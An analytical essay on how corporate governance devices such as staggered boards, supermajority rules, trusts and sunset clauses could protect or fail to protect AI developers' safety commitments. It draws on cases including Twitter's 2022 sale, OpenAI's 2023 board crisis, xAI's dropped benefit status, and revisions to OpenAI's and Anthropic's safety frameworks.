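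For about two decades the independent directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer. Counter-boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed the investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

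The critics believe Anthropic's designers included what they call a "kill switch" because of this risk. It lets a supermajority of investors dismiss the guardians. Fortune (2026) reports that the critics therefore consider Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, although it does not remove the underlying conflict.

Two failures among three companies are few cases to generalise from, and Ben & Jerry's differs from Anthropic in an important way. Its independent directors could take a public position on one product, but Unilever owned the business and could find another way to sell it. Anthropic's trustees choose directors, who would control the company's models, staff and contracts. They would be harder to bypass, and a serious mistake by them would be harder to undo. That strengthens the case for some kind of override, but it also matters who holds it. An override held by outside investors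 would let them check overzealous trustees, but might also let them remove a costly safety commitment. If the founders hold the deciding votes instead, investors lose most of their protection against the founders and the trustees acting together.

Secrecy makes these objections harder to answer. Before the listing, loops argued that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to appoint directors in a particular way. The company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so people outside it have a reasonable interest in knowing who governs it. Investors do too, because a failsafe that nobody can see reassures neither them nor the public.

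### How other developers' boards can change hands

Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, which is true of the combination but not of every part. When Facebook, now Meta, listed in 2012, its charter provided for annual elections as long as its ten-vote shares carried a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owned about a third of those shares, but he controlled most of the company's votes because other holders had given him the right to vote theirs. If the ten-vote shares lost their majority, the board would split into three classes, shareholders could remove directors only for cause, and certain changes to the charter and bylaws would require two-thirds of all votes. Meta's founder, like Anthropic's, did not need a staggered board while he controlled the vote.

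| Developer | Who can choose most of the board | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The end of the trust's special share, and then the votes to elect new directors |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | A change to the foundation's special rights |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | The founders' agreement, or the loss of their voting majority |
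| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | His agreement, or the loss of his voting majority followed by two elections |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | His agreement, or the loss of his voting control |

At all five companies, concentrated votes or special appointment rights obstruct a hostile buyer much more than the timing of elections does. Alphabet elects its whole board every year, yet a buyer who owned every share not held by its founders would still struggle to win a seat. Staggered terms and supermajority rules would matter at these companies mainly after a founder dies, sells or loses control.

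The companies differ more in how quickly the people in control could change the board. OpenAI's foundation can replace directors of the for-profit company at any time, while a founder with a majority of the votes at Alphabet or Meta would have to wait at most until the next annual meeting. A safety commitment at Meta therefore depends heavily on one person. The Straits Times observes that power at Anthropic is spread across seven colleagues. Anthropic's trust is another group that must agree with them or be overruled.

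Voting control can also protect a company from shareholders who want it to be more careful. Investors tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Shareholders with ordinary voting rights might have forced a change sooner, though many might have preferred the profits.

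As with staggered boards, founders who want this kind of control have to take it early. The Legal 500 reports that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, are defending a case in the Court of Chancery over their attempt to add founder control seven years after listing. Meta's recapitalisation to preserve Zuckerberg's control has also been challenged in that court. A supermajority rule for safety commitments would raise fewer doubts about founders' self-interest, but shareholders who bought before it existed would still have to approve it.

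OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring fixed terms in another way, through an agreement with state attorneys general on which the restructuring rested. Changing those terms requires the consent of officials who have no stake in the share price, though they could still agree to a change. A critic of the company's governance told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

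## How boards and safety commitments were actually reversed

The charters of today's AI developers are too new to have been tested much by hostile buyers or lawsuits. But between 2022 and 2026, several technology companies either lost the directors who had made a contested decision or dropped a commitment they had made to the public. These cases show how fast such reversals can happen and whether a staggered board or a supermajority rule would have slowed them. The earliest involves Twitter, the only one of these companies that had both a staggered board and a poison pill while a buyer was pursuing it.

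### Twitter agrees to a sale, 2022

Elon Musk disclosed a stake of about 9 per cent in Twitter on 4 April 2022. On 14 April he offered $54.20 a share for the rest, which valued the company at about $44 billion, and the next day the directors adopted a poison pill with a 15 per cent ownership limit. The directors served staggered three-year terms, shareholders could remove them only for cause, and the annual meeting on 25 May was almost certainly too close for Musk to nominate candidates. To take control against the board's will, he would have had to win elections in 2023 and 2024, the second about 25 months after his offer.

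Twitter's directors agreed to sell the company to Musk on 25 April, eleven days after his offer. By then he had lined up about $46.5 billion of financing, and his price was 38 per cent above the share price before his stake became public. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the sale was the best course for shareholders. The directors were free to refuse, but under the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors who decide to sell a company for cash must seek the best price reasonably available. They could have asked Musk to keep Twitter's rules on abuse and misinformation, but they could not have accepted a lower price in return. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have more freedom to do so.

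Musk caused most of the delay that followed. He tried to withdraw in July, and Twitter sued to hold him to the agreement. He completed the purchase on 27 October, 196 days after his offer and one day before a deadline set by the Court of Chancery. Twitter's directors had spent the summer fighting for a change of control that their poison pill and staggered terms could have obstructed.

Musk then became the sole director. The following week he dismissed about half of the staff, saying that the company was losing more than $4 million a day, but he said its commitment to moderating content had not changed. In December the company dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside organisations that advised it on harmful content. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that the number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80 per cent since the purchase, and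 the number of directly employed moderators by 52 per cent. Musk's supporters regarded much of the earlier moderation as censorship and welcomed the change. Critics saw the staffing figures as proof that the company had abandoned its policy in practice.

This was a reversal by replacement, but the old directors consented to it, so their staggered terms added no delay. A supermajority rule might have had more effect. The sale needed a majority of the outstanding shares, and shareholders approved it overwhelmingly in September. If the charter had required 80 per cent of all shares for a merger, the result would have been in doubt, because fewer than 80 per cent were present at the May vote on ending the staggered board. Turnout would probably have been higher for the sale, since Musk was offering far more than the market price. Still, such a rule could have blocked the deal, whatever he planned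 to do about safety.

### OpenAI's directors leave, November 2023

OpenAI's directors had more security on paper than any staggered board provides. The non-profit that controlled the company had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so nobody could vote them out.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and the other two were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. Altman was back four days later, after what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

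The staff had an unusually strong position. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. According to TheWrap, customers that had built their products entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4 began to look for a second supplier.

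If OpenAI's directors had refused to give way, they would have kept their seats and the legal rights to the models, but probably lost nine-tenths of the people who knew how to run and improve those models. Circon had a similar but slower problem with its sales force during its takeover fight in the 1990s. Staggered terms would not have given OpenAI's directors more time, because they never faced an election. A supermajority rule for removing them would not have helped either, since they resigned as part of a negotiated settlement.

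People still disagree about how far this was a reversal on safety. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, prompted the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be true, because a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

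OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in 2023 when they fired the chief executive, and people with no vote on the board reversed the decision in less than a week. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim but that she could see the same thing happening there. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors, but they cannot make researchers stay. Safety-minded staff could also use this power to protect a commitment, by threatening to leave if a new board dropped it, though at OpenAI the staff overwhelmingly sided with the chief executive.

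### xAI gives up its public benefit status

Musk founded the AI developer xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its progress each year and publish a report on its public impact.

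In August 2025 CNBC reported that, according to Nevada records, xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by 9 May 2024, about fourteen months after its founding. xAI had not announced the change or given reasons for it, and the change took about fifteen months to become widely known. Critics pointed to the timing, because Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. Dropping the status ended xAI's duty to report, but it may have changed little in the company's daily work. The status had never required xAI to run any particular safety test.

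The people already in charge made this change, so staggered terms would not have slowed it. A supermajority rule might have, depending on how many votes Musk and his allies held. Musk's voting power at SpaceX, his rocket company, which now owns the business, gives an idea of how hard he would be to outvote. He said in May 2026 that xAI would stop being a separate company and become part of SpaceX (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*). SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, states that Musk can elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the other directors as long as he holds most of the combined vote.

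Critics of this arrangement calculated in a letter that it would give Musk 79 per cent of the votes with 42 per cent of the equity (Fortune, 2026). With those votes, he could satisfy a two-thirds rule alone. Under an 80 per cent rule, he would need one more percentage point from the 21 that other shareholders hold. Only Class B shareholders can dismiss him, and the critics wrote that "as a mathematical matter" this could happen only if he voted against himself. To restrain a founder with this much control, a charter would have to count the other shareholders' votes separately, for example by requiring a majority of the shares that the founder does not own.

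### OpenAI rewrites its safety framework, April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it first introduced in December 2023. Some changes made the framework clearer or more demanding, but two loosened commitments.

OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for before releasing a model. Its earlier framework had covered the danger that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, for instance during an election. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead address this danger through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also set five criteria for the risks it would track most closely, which had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate in their effects or impossible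 to remedy.

The other change, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets the company lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities there and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are serious on paper, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

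Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found safety experts divided. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular use. But he was pleased to see an update, which he noted was not strictly required. The AI researcher Gary Marcus read the clause on rivals as a sign that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade particular risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them.

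An AI safety researcher from outside the company, speaking anonymously, defended the removal of persuasion. He thought the terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with manipulation, which is harder to test for before release than help with a weapon. This is a fair point about testing, but it is less convincing about enforcement, because a company usually discovers a breach of its terms only after someone has used the model.

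Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model if it had taken appropriate precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after OpenAI had added its safeguards.

OpenAI can revise the framework without a board vote. A group of internal safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. OpenAI's management appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that management can decide without it. The board's safety committee may review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

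A staggered board would therefore have added no delay. A rule requiring seven of nine directors to approve any weakening of the safety commitments would have helped only if it also took the decision away from the chief executive. Since October 2025 the safety committee has had explicit authority to order changes to safety procedures and halt releases, but someone on it has to notice a problem and be willing to act.

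### Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. People took one passage, quoted by PC Gamer, as a promise to pause. In it, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

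It was the largest in a series of changes. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several earlier changes that narrowed the company's promises.

| Date | What Anthropic narrowed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | The short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided would lead to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability did not justify the stricter safeguards |
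| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The security standard for its third level would not cover sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |

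Each reason is plausible by itself, and outsiders would find it hard to say which revisions were mistakes. The first revision doubled the time allowed for evaluations after Anthropic finished its latest ones three days late, a breach it disclosed in October 2024. The delay was probably harmless, but a rule is a weak constraint if the company relaxes it after missing it.

Anthropic gave reasons besides competition for its February 2026 rewrite. It said its tests had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that later levels would require. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation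 RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. This would have kept the pause commitment in name, but the company thought it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. An open reversal at least tells the public what has changed, which a looser definition might not.

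Anthropic kept part of the commitment. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors in building highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes its lead is significant. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own fall short. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless rivals, the situation that most people worry about. The commentator thezvi concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable.

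No director had to leave for this change to happen. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving them. The trust did not gain a majority of the board until seven weeks later. If the policy had required the trustees' consent, they could have blocked the change.

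Version 3.0 requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report in one case, when the company's argument for going ahead with a model depends heavily on the claim that rivals pose similar risks. But this rule is part of the policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the trust.

A clause in the charter would have been harder to change. Anthropic was still private in February 2026, and a few investors in a private company can approve a charter amendment in writing within days or weeks. At a listed company, directors would have to call a shareholder meeting, which usually takes two or three months. Requiring approval from two-thirds of the outstanding shares might stop the amendment at a company with low turnout, but large investors who regard a pause as expensive would probably turn out to vote for its removal. The clause would therefore probably delay a reversal by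 weeks or months, far less than the one to two years that an effective staggered board imposes on a hostile newcomer.

### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic, February 2026

On the day version 3.0 took effect, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon was using Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million and wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth gave the company until the evening of 27 February to lift those limits. Officials threatened, among other measures, to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

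The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use that Anthropic ruled out, but it objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The company refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the supply-chain label. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic challenged the government's action in court in March.

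The limits on surveillance and weapons were not part of the new scaling policy, although some commentators connected the refusal with it because both came in the same week. That policy deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to documents such as the company's usage policy. In one week, the same leaders under the same charter gave up one commitment and kept another despite considerable harm to the company, so the strength of the board's protection cannot explain the difference. The leaders probably judged that pausing alone would not make the world safer, but that refusing these two uses would be effective even if only one company did it.

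If Anthropic's leaders had wanted more time, staggered board terms would have been little help. The government allowed three days and did not need a vote from anyone at the company to cancel a contract. An order under the Defense Production Act would have applied regardless of who sat on the board. A charter clause forbidding certain military uses might have made it easier for directors to refuse, because they could have argued that they had no authority to agree, but it would not have overridden a valid federal order.

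Government pressure could also eventually lead investors to replace the board. Those who lost money because the company refused the government's terms might try to elect directors who would accept them, and a staggered board would slow that effort. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares when the dispute began, so nobody could try this by buying stock on the open market.

### How far these cases can be trusted

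These six cases were chosen because they became news, so they cannot be used to estimate how often reversals come by one route or the other. They are also not independent. Musk was central to two of them, OpenAI to two and Anthropic to two, so the habits of a few leaders could explain much of the pattern. Twitter's commitments concerned abuse and misinformation on a social network, and xAI's benefit status was broader than any safety policy.

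The cases also leave out anything a company managed to hide. xAI's change of status took about fifteen months to come to light even though it was in public records. A cut in testing that left the written policy unchanged might never appear on a list like this.

A greater difficulty is that the cases leave out reversals that never happened. No hostile buyer has taken over a leading AI developer and cancelled its safety framework. Perhaps few buyers want to, or perhaps the founders' votes and the special rights of trusts and foundations have deterred them. The takeover studies had the same problem, since they could not observe bids that nobody made. A rule requiring a large majority of directors might also discourage executives from proposing to weaken a policy, and the public would see only an unchanged policy. The cases therefore cannot show that staggered boards and supermajority rules are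 useless.

Secure seats do not guarantee that directors will resist pressure. Twitter's directors had a staggered board and a poison pill but agreed to a sale in eleven days. OpenAI's directors could not be voted out by shareholders, yet most of them left within a week. The revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic also show that a company can weaken its safety framework without any change of directors.

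Estimates of delay have to assume that everyone would have behaved the same way under different rules, which is unlikely. If Anthropic had needed a shareholder vote to change its policy, it might have written a vaguer pause commitment in 2023, or none. If Musk had faced a merger threshold of 80 per cent, he might have offered more or gone elsewhere. The table therefore gives only the direct effect of the rules.

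| Case | Route | Delay from a staggered board | Delay from a supermajority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Twitter, April to October 2022 | Replacement, with the directors' consent | None in practice; up to about 25 months if the directors had refused to sell | Possibly a permanent block, if a merger had needed 80% of all shares |
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Replacement, through resignations under pressure from staff and investors | None | None |
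| xAI's benefit status, by May 2024 | Incumbents | None | None if Musk and his allies held enough votes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Incumbents | None | None, unless the charter had first taken the decision away from the chief executive |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Incumbents | None | Weeks or months if the commitment had been in the charter, longer if turnout was low |
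| Pentagon's demand to Anthropic, February 2026 | Government pressure, which the incumbents resisted | None | None against a valid federal order |

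## How long a delay should last and when it should end

If a staggered board or a supermajority rule can slow the reversal of a safety commitment, whoever writes the charter has to decide how much delay is worthwhile. A longer delay gives people more time to stop a bad decision but also postpones good ones. Social scientists have studied this trade-off as a problem of precommitment, the practice of restricting one's own later choices.

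### Binding a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the story as his model in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) and notes that many writers have described constitutions the same way. He quotes Spinoza, who thought kings followed Ulysses's example when they told their judges to disregard any royal command that broke established law.

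Elster's essay *Ulises revisitado* gives several reasons why people abandon their plans. One is passion, in a broad sense that includes drunkenness and craving. For example, someone who plans to take a taxi home from a party may feel fit to drive after a few drinks.

Impatience can also lead a developer to abandon a plan to test a model. Many psychologists think people value a reward that is t months away at its full value divided by 1 + kt, where k measures how impatient they are. Suppose k is 0.5, and a developer can gain 60 by releasing a model untested or 100 by testing it for two months first. Six months before the untested model could be released, the untested release is worth 15 and the tested one 20, so the developer plans to test. When that date arrives, the values are 60 and 50, so it releases the model untested, even though only the date has changed.

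People also abandon plans because other people's actions have changed their incentives. An employer may promise to dismiss its newest workers first if business turns bad, so that experienced staff will stay. But when business does turn bad, the employer would rather dismiss its least productive workers. Workers who foresee this don't believe the promise unless a union can enforce it.

According to Elster, delay can help with passion and impatience but cannot make a promise credible when the incentive to break it will outlast the delay. Anthropic justified dropping its pause commitment by pointing to less careful rivals, who would still have been there 13 months later. Only someone able to enforce the commitment, as the union does for the workers, could have helped with that problem.

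Elster also came to doubt that societies bind themselves at all, partly because of the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try only to bind others. The French constitution of 1791, for example, barred the king from moving troops to within about 59 kilometres of the legislature, but the king had no part in writing it. Similarly, a 51 per cent majority in an assembly may require a 67 per cent vote to undo its work because it expects to become a minority. Founders who adopt a staggered board before listing do much the same, since they mostly restrict future shareholders.

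*Corporate Constitutionalism* (Kahan and Rock, 2003) defends such arrangements as a choice shareholders may sensibly make for themselves. Scattered shareholders cannot bargain with a buyer, but a board can refuse an offer, look for rival bidders or wait. Its example is the soap maker Neutrogena, which put itself up for sale in 1991, when its shares traded at about $20, and withdrew because buyers showed too little interest. Johnson & Johnson bought it three years later for $35.25 a share. Shareholders who might otherwise sell too early can gain by giving directors the power to hold out.

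The two professors argue that shareholders consent to a staggered board by voting for it or by buying shares when the company lists, and that courts should normally respect that choice. This reasoning applies only partly to safety commitments. Shareholders who bind themselves to get a better price keep the gain, while much of the benefit of a safety commitment goes to people who own no shares and never took part in the choice.

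### Passing impulses and lasting interests

A delay stops a decision only if the reasons for the decision fade before the delay ends. Elster's example is the Christmas club, a savings scheme whose members could not withdraw their money until late November. Members wanted to rule out sudden withdrawals, but not all withdrawals, since some might be sensible. Similarly, if a majority of directors still want to drop a testing rule when the waiting period ends, they can.

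A supermajority rule sets a number of votes rather than a waiting period, so it can block a change that a majority has wanted for years. If seven of nine directors must agree, any three can refuse for as long as they stay on the board, whatever their reasons. In the 1780s, most members of the French assembly saw the king's power to suspend a law as a way to let passions cool. The Americans instead required two-thirds of Congress to override a president's veto, because they worried about lasting interests, such as those of debtors who wanted the states to print money.

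In *James Buchanan and Supermajority Rules* (Law & Liberty), Michael Rappaport recommends supermajority rules where special interests disproportionately favour passing a measure. This describes a vote to weaken a safety commitment fairly well, because the shareholders and managers who would profit take part in the decision, while most people who would bear the risk do not. But the directors who hold the veto may have interests of their own. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) sets out the objection by asking why a minority should have the power to prevent amendments to the American constitution.

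Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that high thresholds also limit the size of the changes that pass. Suppose a framework requires 12 weeks of testing, and nine directors prefer 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 11 and 12 weeks. Each votes for whichever option is closer to their preference. Under simple majority rule, a cut to 3 weeks passes with five votes. If seven votes are needed, the director who prefers 10 weeks has to agree, so the deepest cut that can pass is to 9 weeks.

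A high voting threshold protects a commitment against sudden collapse, but it makes a badly outdated one hard to repair. Gilbert (2019) points out in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that some changes have a fixed cost, regardless of their size. If a developer has to retrain its testers and rebuild its tools for any revision, only a major revision is worth making, but a high threshold favours minor ones.

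### A simple model of delay

Suppose someone proposes to drop a safety commitment, and the company's rules postpone the decision. The net benefit of the delay is

p × s × H − (1 − p) × W

where p is the chance that the change would be harmful, s is the chance that someone stops a harmful change during the delay, H is the harm avoided, and W is the harm of waiting if the change was right. The numbers below are invented.

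In one case, a newcomer seeking control wants to cancel a test because it is expensive, and cancelling it has a 60 per cent chance of being harmful. In the other, the test dates from much weaker models and most experts think it has little value, so the chance of harm is 20 per cent. In both cases, a 13-month delay has a 40 per cent chance of stopping a harmful change, which would avoid $500 million in harm, and each month of unnecessary waiting costs $10 million.

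| | Expensive test | Outdated test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that dropping it is harmful | 60% | 20% |
| Expected gain from the delay | 0.6 × 0.4 × $500m = $120m | 0.2 × 0.4 × $500m = $40m |
| Expected cost of the delay | 0.4 × $130m = $52m | 0.8 × $130m = $104m |
| Net benefit | +$68m | −$64m |

The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the change is harmful exceeds about 39 per cent. People who disagree about staggered boards may therefore agree on how they work and differ only on how often a proposal to weaken a safety policy is harmful.

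The best length for a delay depends on how quickly the chance of stopping a harmful change rises with time. If harmful changes are mostly impulsive, a short delay will stop many of them and a longer one will add little. For example, if the chance is 25 per cent after 3 months, 40 per cent after 13 and 45 per cent after 25, extending the delay from 13 months to 25 adds only 5 percentage points.

| Length of delay | Net benefit, expensive test | Net benefit, outdated test |
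|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +$63m | +$1m |
| 13 months | +$68m | −$64m |
| 25 months | +$35m | −$155m |

On these assumptions, a 3-month delay does almost as well as a 13-month one when the test is worth keeping, and it does little damage when the test is outdated. That favours short delays for anyone who does not know in advance which kind of proposal will come up. But if a large investor with a lasting financial interest is behind the change, the chance of stopping it may stay near zero however long the delay, in which case the delay only does harm.

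The model's results depend heavily on the size of the harm. If a harmful change would cause $5 billion of damage, a 13-month delay has a net benefit of $296 million even for the outdated test. People who expect catastrophic accidents will therefore accept long delays even when the odds of harm are quite low. But waiting can also cause an accident if the developer keeps releasing models during the delay under an old test that misses a new danger. If it holds back its new model instead, it loses mainly money.

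### Thirteen months at the pace of AI

A staggered board makes a challenger wait out the gap between two annual meetings, which can last about 13 months in Delaware. AI models can change a great deal in that time.

The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that the 80 per cent time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, which is between METR's two figures.

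| Delay | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times longer tasks | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 13 months | 4 times | 9.5 times | 22 times |
| 25 months | 15 times | 76 times | About 370 times |

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles a little over three times during a 13-month delay. A challenger who won a first board election when models could complete one-hour tasks would reach the second when they could complete tasks of more than nine hours. If the challenger needed 25 months, models could by then complete tasks of about 76 hours.

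There are good reasons to distrust a projection this precise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error, made recent growth faster, and that spending cannot keep rising as quickly once it is a large part of the total.

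Time horizons also do not measure danger. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it finds that models do worse on messier work. A model that handles tasks nine times as long is not nine times as dangerous, and some risks, such as help with biological weapons, may hardly depend on the ability to do long tasks.

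Even by the slowest of these estimates, models can handle tasks four times as long by the end of a 13-month delay. This strengthens the case both for and against delay, because a harmful reversal does more damage when models are more capable, and a test written at the start is more likely to be obsolete by the end. Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026, so a compulsory 13-month wait before each change would have blocked routine corrections as well as retreats. Delaying only changes that weaken the commitment would avoid much of this problem.

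### Putting the commitment where a delay can reach it

A delay offers little protection if the document that contains it is easy to amend. Poland once had a law requiring two-thirds of parliament to overturn a ruling of the constitutional court. A simple majority could amend that law, so Elster calls the supermajority essentially fictitious. A waiting period written into a safety framework would have the same weakness if the board could quickly delete it.

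The law professor Dhruv Aggarwal argues in *Self-Binding Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that Delaware law already lets companies write substantive policies into their charters and bylaws, though few do. Google's eleven-page charter, for example, does not mention data privacy. Shareholders could sue if a company breached such a clause. This could invite many frivolous lawsuits, but Aggarwal replies that companies could choose only the policies worth the risk and that Delaware's judges would dismiss weak claims quickly. An AI developer could write a short clause that protects a few central promises and the procedure for changing them, and leave the technical detail in its safety framework.

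### Protection that expires

A sunset clause ends a protective device on a set date unless someone renews it. The poison pill that Twitter's directors adopted in April 2022 was due to expire after a year. Constitutions have more often scheduled a review. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for a Council of Censors, elected every seven years, that could propose amendments to a special convention. Poland's constitution of 1791, which lasted only two years, planned an extraordinary assembly every 25 years.

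For shareholders, a natural end date is four or five years after listing, when Johnson and colleagues found that takeover defences started to reduce a company's value. The public may need protection most at that point, because the models will be more capable and the company will be under more pressure to please investors. Opponents of a commitment could wait for it to lapse, while its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it. If renewal required a majority of all outstanding shares, shareholders who did not vote could end the commitment without meaning to, whereas under a frozen charter their absence prevents change.

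A company can set different expiry rules for its staggered board and its safety commitment. The staggered terms could expire after five years unless shareholders renewed them by a majority of votes cast. The commitment could continue unless shareholders voted to change it at a scheduled review. Directors would regularly have to justify their protection to shareholders, and the commitment would not lapse just because shareholders did not vote.

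### Staggering that starts on a trigger

Anthropic's charter and Facebook's 2012 charter both tie staggered terms to the end of the founders' voting control. Lenders have long used similar triggers. Change-of-control clauses in bond contracts, for example, give lenders rights if the borrower gets a new owner. Bainbridge's *Dead Hand and No Hand Pills* lists these clauses among the common forms of corporate precommitment and treats the poison pill as another.

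If a board becomes staggered only after a triggering event, shareholders can still replace all the directors at once in years when nobody threatens the company. But insiders may be able to cause or prevent the event, and an event such as a founder's departure has little to do with whether a safety commitment is still sound. Staggering would also protect whichever directors were in office when it took effect, including any who had already weakened the safety framework.

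Good triggers are events that outsiders can verify and directors cannot easily arrange, such as a new investor acquiring more than 20 per cent of the votes. A charter could stagger the board when that happens and end the staggering two years later. It could also end a particular commitment once a law imposes an equivalent duty, since the company would no longer need to bind itself.

### Two votes and a waiting period

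In Norway, one parliament proposes a constitutional amendment and a later one adopts it, while in Sweden two successive parliaments must pass it. An AI developer's charter could similarly require the directors to approve any weakening of the safety framework twice, 90 days apart, and to publish the proposal and an outside evaluator's opinion in between. Unlike staggered terms, this rule would also slow a reversal by the sitting directors.

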